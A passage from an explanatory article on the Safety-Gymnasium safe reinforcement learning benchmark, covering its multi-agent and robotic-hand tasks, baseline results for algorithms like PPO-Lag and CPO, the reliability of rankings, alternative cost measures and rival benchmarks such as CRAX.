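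None of these scenes has changing colours or backgrounds to distract the agent. Lesy, Troch and colleagues later built a variant called Distracting Safety Gymnasium, in which colours can change at every step and videos can play in the background. Researchers can limit the colour changes to selected objects, such as hazards, to test whether an agent has learned to recognise hazards only by their colour.

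Ji and colleagues' experiments did not cover the vision family. In the README they describe baseline tests of these tasks as still in progress.

### Several agents

When several agents act at once, Ji and colleagues replace the CMDP with a constrained Markov game. All the agents receive the same reward, but each has its own costs and limits:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^i_j(\pi) \le c^i_j \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every cost } j$$

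$\pi$ is the joint policy, which consists of one policy per agent. $J(\pi)$ is the team's expected total reward, $J^i_j(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected total for its $j$-th cost, and $c^i_j$ is the limit on that cost. Both totals give later steps less weight. Each limit applies separately, so one agent's low cost can't offset another's high cost. If two agents each have a limit of 25 and their costs are 5 and 40, the team fails even though the average is 22.5.

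Most of the multi-agent tasks divide one robot among several agents. In 2x4Ant, two agents each control four of Ant's joints. In 4x2Ant, four agents each control the two joints of one leg. In 9|8Humanoid, one agent controls nine of Humanoid's 17 joints and the other controls the remaining eight. Researchers can divide the robots in other ways, but according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Tasks* page, the developers set speed thresholds for only eight combinations.

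These tasks are based on MaMuJoCo, an earlier collection that the Farama Foundation now maintains. In MaMuJoCo's version of Ant, each agent senses its own part of the body and the torso's position and velocity. All agents receive the same reward, and their episodes end together. They have to coordinate because one leg cannot make the body walk by itself.

The divided robots make little use of separate costs, however, because the constraint is a speed limit and the agents share one body. If the Ant goes too fast, all its agents have presumably broken the limit, even if one leg produced most of the speed.

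MultiGoal puts two robots, either Points or Ants, on the same floor with a red goal and a blue goal. Each robot earns reward only for approaching and reaching the goal of its own colour. MultiGoal therefore does not match the constrained Markov game above, in which all agents share a reward. A robot has no incentive to help the other, and has reason to stay out of its way only if a collision would slow it down or incur a cost.

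Collisions between robots may not be penalised in *MultiGoal*. Safety-Gymnasium's page for the task says the robots must avoid each other, but it lists costs only for hazards at level 1 and for hazards and vases at level 2. Researchers who want to study these collisions should check whether the software penalises them.

### Robotic hands and arms

The remaining tasks run on Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs many copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor. This speeds up training for complicated robots such as the Shadow Hand, a robotic hand with 24 joints, 20 of which the agent can control.

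In the Hand Over task, two Shadow Hands face each other with their palms up. A ball drops near the right hand, which has to catch it and throw it to the left hand. The hands cannot reach each other, so the right hand cannot pass or roll the ball across. The agent receives 398 numbers at each step and sends back 40, one for each joint it controls. A second task has one hand upright and lets both hands move and rotate, which raises the number of controls to 52.

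Both tasks use the same reward:

$$r_t = \exp\big(-0.2\,(\alpha\, d_{p,t} + d_{r,t})\big)$$

Here $d_{p,t}$ is the distance from the ball to its target, $d_{r,t}$ is the difference between their orientations, and $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of the two. The reward is 1 when both differences are 0, and it approaches 0 as they grow.

The costs concern the angles of the forefinger's joints. Each task comes with a choice of two constraints:

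- Safety Joint limits the joint that swings the forefinger from side to side. It can move 20 degrees either way, but any angle beyond 10 degrees has a cost of 1 per step.
- Safety Finger keeps that limit and adds two joints that bend the finger. They can move from 0 to 90 degrees but must stay between 22.5 and 67.5.

Under Safety Finger, a straight finger is therefore as unsafe as a fully bent one. The cost is still 1 if all three joints are outside their limits, no matter how far.

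Safety-Gymnasium explains that these limits exist because a policy that works well in simulation can damage a real hand by using its joints too forcefully. The agent is therefore protecting the robot's own body, instead of the objects around it as in the navigation tasks. But the constraint is only a rough stand-in for damage because it measures joint angles and not force, so a finger that slams back and forth between −9 and 9 degrees incurs no cost.

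The other Isaac Gym robot is FreightFranka, a robotic arm on a mobile base. Its two tasks are to close a drawer and to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. The developers took the idea from automated warehouses. In the multi-agent versions, the agents control different kinds of machinery, whereas the two hands are built the same way.

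## What the baseline experiments found, and who uses the benchmark

Ji and colleagues tested existing algorithms on 54 tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Forty were navigation tasks (five robots, each on four tasks at two levels), six were single-agent velocity tasks, and eight were multi-agent velocity tasks. On the velocity tasks, most of the safe RL algorithms stayed within the limit and still performed well. On the navigation tasks, many of them exceeded it, and on some level 2 tasks the algorithms that stayed within it barely did the task.

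### The algorithms in SafePO

The experiments used Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), a library of 16 algorithms that the team released with the benchmark. Six of them, including PPO, don't account for cost and serve only as references, although the paper's abstract describes all 16 as safe RL algorithms. The other ten are designed to keep cost within the limit, mostly in one of two ways.

Lagrangian methods combine reward and cost into one objective:

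$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $J_r$ is the policy's average total reward, $J_c$ is its average total cost and $d$ is the cost limit. The weight $\lambda$ is the penalty, like the collision fine in the self-driving car example. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

However, the penalty lags behind the cost. It keeps rising until the cost has fallen below the limit, and by then it may be high enough to make the agent overcautious. The penalty then drops, and the cost can climb again. CPPO-PID, a variant in SafePO, reduces these swings by also basing the penalty on the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is changing.

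CPO and related algorithms apply the cost limit at each update instead of gradually adjusting a penalty. CPO considers policies close to the current one and looks for the highest reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. The predictions are approximate, so a policy predicted to meet the limit can still exceed it.

### Results on the velocity tasks

Ji and colleagues report that on the velocity tasks the Lagrangian form of PPO, called PPO-Lag, cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. Both figures follow from their main table, which gives reward as a fraction of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the limit:

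| Robot | PPO cost | PPO-Lag cost | PPO-Lag reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 38.33 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| HalfCheetah | 36.77 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Hopper | 22.00 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Humanoid | 38.42 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Swimmer | 6.61 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Walker2d | 36.11 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Average | 29.71 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The loss of reward is roughly what the task requires. Each speed limit is half of PPO's top speed, so even an excellent safe policy would earn much less reward than PPO.

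The paper's text also says that every safe RL algorithm stayed within the limit on these tasks, but the reported costs were above it in four of 48 cases. With Swimmer, PPO-Lag had a cost of 27.68 and FOCOPS, another SafePO algorithm, had 32.62. TRPO-Lag, the Lagrangian form of the older Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) algorithm, had 25.23 with HalfCheetah and 59.85 with Humanoid, the only serious failure of the four.

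The Lagrangian algorithm MAPPO-Lag met the limit on seven of the eight multi-agent tasks. MACPO, the multi-agent version of CPO, met it on four.

### Results in navigation

In navigation the algorithms differed much more. These are some of the scores for the Point robot in Goal level 1:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 |
| TRPO-Lag | 18.99 | 22.87 |
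| PCPO | 18.79 | 20.48 |
| PPO-Lag | 12.46 | 37.62 |
| CUP | 11.99 | 18.15 |

TRPO-Lag earned 28% less reward than PPO and met the limit. CPO earned slightly more than TRPO-Lag but exceeded the limit by about 10%. Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 that any agent that breaks the limit should rank below every agent that meets it. That rule places CPO below even CUP, which earned little more than half CPO's reward. The rule makes sense if the limit is a real safety requirement, but here the ranking depends heavily on a difference of 2.44 in a noisy average.

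The main single-agent table covers only level 1 of the navigation tasks. The level 2 scores are in an appendix, and some of them are far worse:

| Task | PPO reward | PPO cost | Best reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Goal level 2 | 86.14 | 165.60 | 4.44 |
| Car, Goal level 2 | 31.59 | 215.74 | 3.28 |
| Doggo, Goal level 2 | 42.04 | 123.30 | 0.28 |
| Ant, Circle level 2 | 84.80 | 736.00 | 66.75 |

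With Doggo, seven of the eight constrained algorithms had zero cost and a reward below 0.1 because they hardly approached the goal. Judged by cost alone, these would be among the best results in the paper. Level 2 is not always this difficult. In Circle, TRPO-Lag kept 79% of PPO's reward at that level, with a cost of 22.75.

Doggo had also failed in Ray and colleagues' earlier experiments. PPO earned high rewards with Doggo, so the robot could learn to walk and reach goals. But across the six Doggo tasks with constraints, PPO-Lag's average reward was 0.0% of PPO's, and TRPO-Lag's was 5.4%.

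Dividing every reward by PPO's can also mislead. In Push level 1 with Point, an algorithm called RCPO has the highest normalised reward in the table, 5.30, mainly because PPO earned only 0.82. CPO also earned more than PPO in Circle level 1 with Point, 92.10 compared with 54.57, so PPO's score is not an upper limit there.

The results also cover only part of the benchmark. The tables have no scores for three of SafePO's 16 algorithms, all three unconstrained, or for the vision tasks and the robotic hands and arms.

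### Why CPO did better than in 2019

Ray and colleagues found that CPO broke the limit far more than Lagrangian methods did. They measured this with a normalised violation:

$$\bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

A score of 0 means the policy met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. Across Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, CPO scored 0.593, PPO-Lag 0.026 and TRPO-Lag 0.018. This surprised the researchers, because CPO's inventors had found the opposite. The researchers attributed their result to approximation errors in CPO.

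Applying the same formula to the 2023 scores gives a different picture. The table compares averages over the nine level 1 tasks that the two benchmarks share:

| Algorithm | Reward, 2019 | Reward, 2023 | Violation, 2019 | Violation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The two Lagrangian methods hardly changed, while CPO became much safer and earned less reward. The change in CPO most likely comes from the code, so much of its apparent weakness in 2019 was probably due to OpenAI's implementation. Ji and colleagues also ran that original implementation, and in Goal level 1 with Point its cost was 1.99 times the limit, compared with 1.10 for SafePO's version. With Car the figures were 2.49 and 1.63.

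PPO-Lag still met the limit more often, on 14 of the 20 level 1 navigation tasks, compared with nine for CPPO-PID and eight each for CPO and TRPO-Lag. Ji and colleagues nevertheless recommend CPPO-PID as safer than PPO-Lag because it spent less time far above the limit during training.

### How reliable the rankings are

Other researchers have obtained very different scores on the same tasks. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained TRPO-Lag for 10 million steps on Goal level 1 with Point and got a final reward of −1.57, compared with 18.99 in the 2023 results. CPO ended with −0.36 instead of 20.52. Different settings, including a much slower adjustment of $\lambda$ in the later experiments, may account for much of the gap.

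In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much settings and chance affect results on a newer benchmark with similar tasks. Limiting PPO to smaller policy changes per update raised PPO-Lag's reward in a pushing task from 25 to 81, moving it from well behind FOCOPS to well ahead. They also trained each algorithm 20 times from different random starting points, or "seeds". The margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

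By that standard, the 2023 baselines rest on few runs. Ji and colleagues evaluated each trained policy ten times, and most of the Ant averages appear to cover 20 episodes, which would mean only two seeds. Small differences in those tables are probably very weak evidence that one algorithm is better than another.

### Who uses the benchmark

Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe RL with continuous control, in which a robot's actions are quantities such as forces instead of choices from a list. Much of this use comes through other software, such as OmniSafe, a larger library of safe RL algorithms built by several of the same Peking University researchers. Tomilin and colleagues used OmniSafe's version of PPO-Lag to train Ant on the velocity task. The reward levelled off near 3,000, close to the 3,222 that Ji and colleagues reported, while the cost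 hovered around 25.

The benchmark also supplies data for offline RL, in which an agent learns from recordings of earlier behaviour without exploring. This suits safety research because the agent does nothing dangerous while it learns. The collection Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL) contains recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes DSRL's 38 datasets, which come from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Researchers were still using DSRL in November 2026, when *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reported experiments that all used it.

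Some researchers use the tasks for purposes other than safety. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on eight Goal and Button tasks because these tasks contain many objects that the agent can only partly see. That paper cites OpenAI's Safety Gym, while *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the name "Safety Gym" but cites Ji and colleagues. The confusion matters because scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

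### Has anyone solved the hard tasks?

Newer algorithms have improved on the 2023 baselines at level 1. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced EVO and trained it with six seeds on navigation and velocity tasks. In navigation, EVO started above the limit of 25 but quickly fell below it and stayed there. It earned about as much reward as CPO, which exceeded the limit in Goal level 1 with the Point robot.

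Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) used harder tests in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. Their algorithm, COX-Q, reuses stored experience, which makes learning faster but usually makes costs harder to control. They tested it at level 2 on Goal with Point and on Button with Point and with Car, and at level 1 on Button with Car and Push with Point. They also lowered the cost limit to 10. They report that COX-Q learned quickly, kept costs under control while collecting data, and was competitive with other methods on safety in the final tests.

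A method can be competitive without solving the task, and these experiments leave out the robots that are hardest to control. Li and colleagues used only Point and Car for navigation, as did the two papers on object-centric models and underestimation bias. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) used only Car. It tested a safety filter, which hands control to a cautious backup policy when predicted safety falls too low. None of this work shows that an agent can walk Doggo safely through Goal level 2.

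The strongest claim of progress on vision comes from SafeDreamer, a 2023 method by several members of the Safety-Gymnasium team. It learns a model of its surroundings and uses that model to plan. Its developers reported nearly zero cost on several of the benchmark's tasks, including some where the agent had only camera images. Li and colleagues left SafeDreamer out of their comparison because it works so differently from methods that learn without a model.

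Learning from images is still difficult for more standard algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues trained four of them, including PPO, on eight tasks of their own. On five, none learned anything useful from images. On the other three, every algorithm got less reward with images than with ordinary sensor readings, and the algorithms designed for safety did not reliably stay within the safety limit.

### Is average total cost the right measure?

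Eckel and colleagues object that a few long, severe violations can add up to the same total cost as many brief ones. A robot that spends 25 steps in a row inside a hazard gets the same score as one that briefly enters the edge of one 25 times. They argue that the first robot is more dangerous, and that the second learns more about where the boundary is.

They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC):

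$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right]$$

$D$ is a batch of episodes collected during training. For each episode $\tau$, $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. In a 1,000-step episode, the ratio $d_\tau^{\max}/l_\tau$ is 0.025 if 25 unsafe steps occur in a row, but 0.001 if they all occur separately. The researchers calculate EMCC for each third of training and, on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, average only the worst tenth of the values.

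The measure changes some rankings a lot. In Circle level 1 with Point, TRPO-Lag had an EMCC of 0.77 in the middle third of training, while SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian algorithm that reuses stored experience, had 0.26, which means it explored much more safely by EMCC. But SAC-Lag was unsafe on 33% of its training steps, compared with 17% for TRPO-Lag, and its final policy had an average cost of 182.

SAC-Lag's behavior in Goal level 1 is hard to call safe, since its final reward of 25.73 and cost of 57.07 resemble those of PPO, which ignores hazards. An agent that drives straight through hazards on its way to the goal leaves each one quickly, so its EMCC stays low. The comparison is also uneven because each batch contained 20 Circle episodes for TRPO-Lag but one for SAC-Lag, and the worst of 20 episodes will usually look worse than a single one. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together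 with the cost curve.

An average cost can hide large differences between episodes. In the baseline experiments on Goal level 1, CPO's final policies had an average cost of 42.6, but the worse half of the test episodes averaged 85.2, so the better half must have averaged zero.

Gao and colleagues designed EVO to deal with this kind of variation between episodes. It estimates how far the costliest episodes exceed the average and adds a safety margin to the average cost. If the average cost is 15 and the estimated margin is 12, EVO treats a limit of 25 as exceeded, because the total is 27. Extreme episodes are rare, which makes the margin hard to estimate, so EVO reuses episodes from earlier policies to get more examples.

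Ray and colleagues point out that a lower average cost over training means fewer unsafe things happened, and that researchers can use the average to compare training runs of different lengths. Estimating the average also takes fewer episodes than estimating the worst cases. It works well as a first test, and researchers can report a measure of the worst episodes alongside it.

### Rival benchmarks

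GUARD, another safe RL benchmark, has a wide range of robots and tasks but concentrates on algorithms derived from TRPO. CRAX is a more direct successor to Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues built it on MJX, a version of MuJoCo that can simulate thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor.

CRAX's main advantage over Safety-Gymnasium is speed. On the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, and ran out of memory beyond 256 parallel copies of the environment. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second with Humanoid and around a million on two other tasks. Its developers estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks, would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium. But Safety-Gymnasium is faster when only a few copies are running.

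PPO-Lag was again cautious in CRAX, where it met the limit in 96% of tasks but rarely earned the highest reward. FOCOPS did better than it had in the 2023 results. It met the limit in 83% of CRAX tasks and was one of the two strongest algorithms overall, whereas in 2023 it had met the limit in only seven of Safety-Gymnasium's 20 level 1 navigation tasks.

CRAX cannot yet replace everything in Safety-Gymnasium. MJX does not support some types of collision, and Tomilin and colleagues left multi-agent methods for future work. They also deliberately made the navigation tasks harder, so researchers cannot compare scores on those tasks with earlier results.
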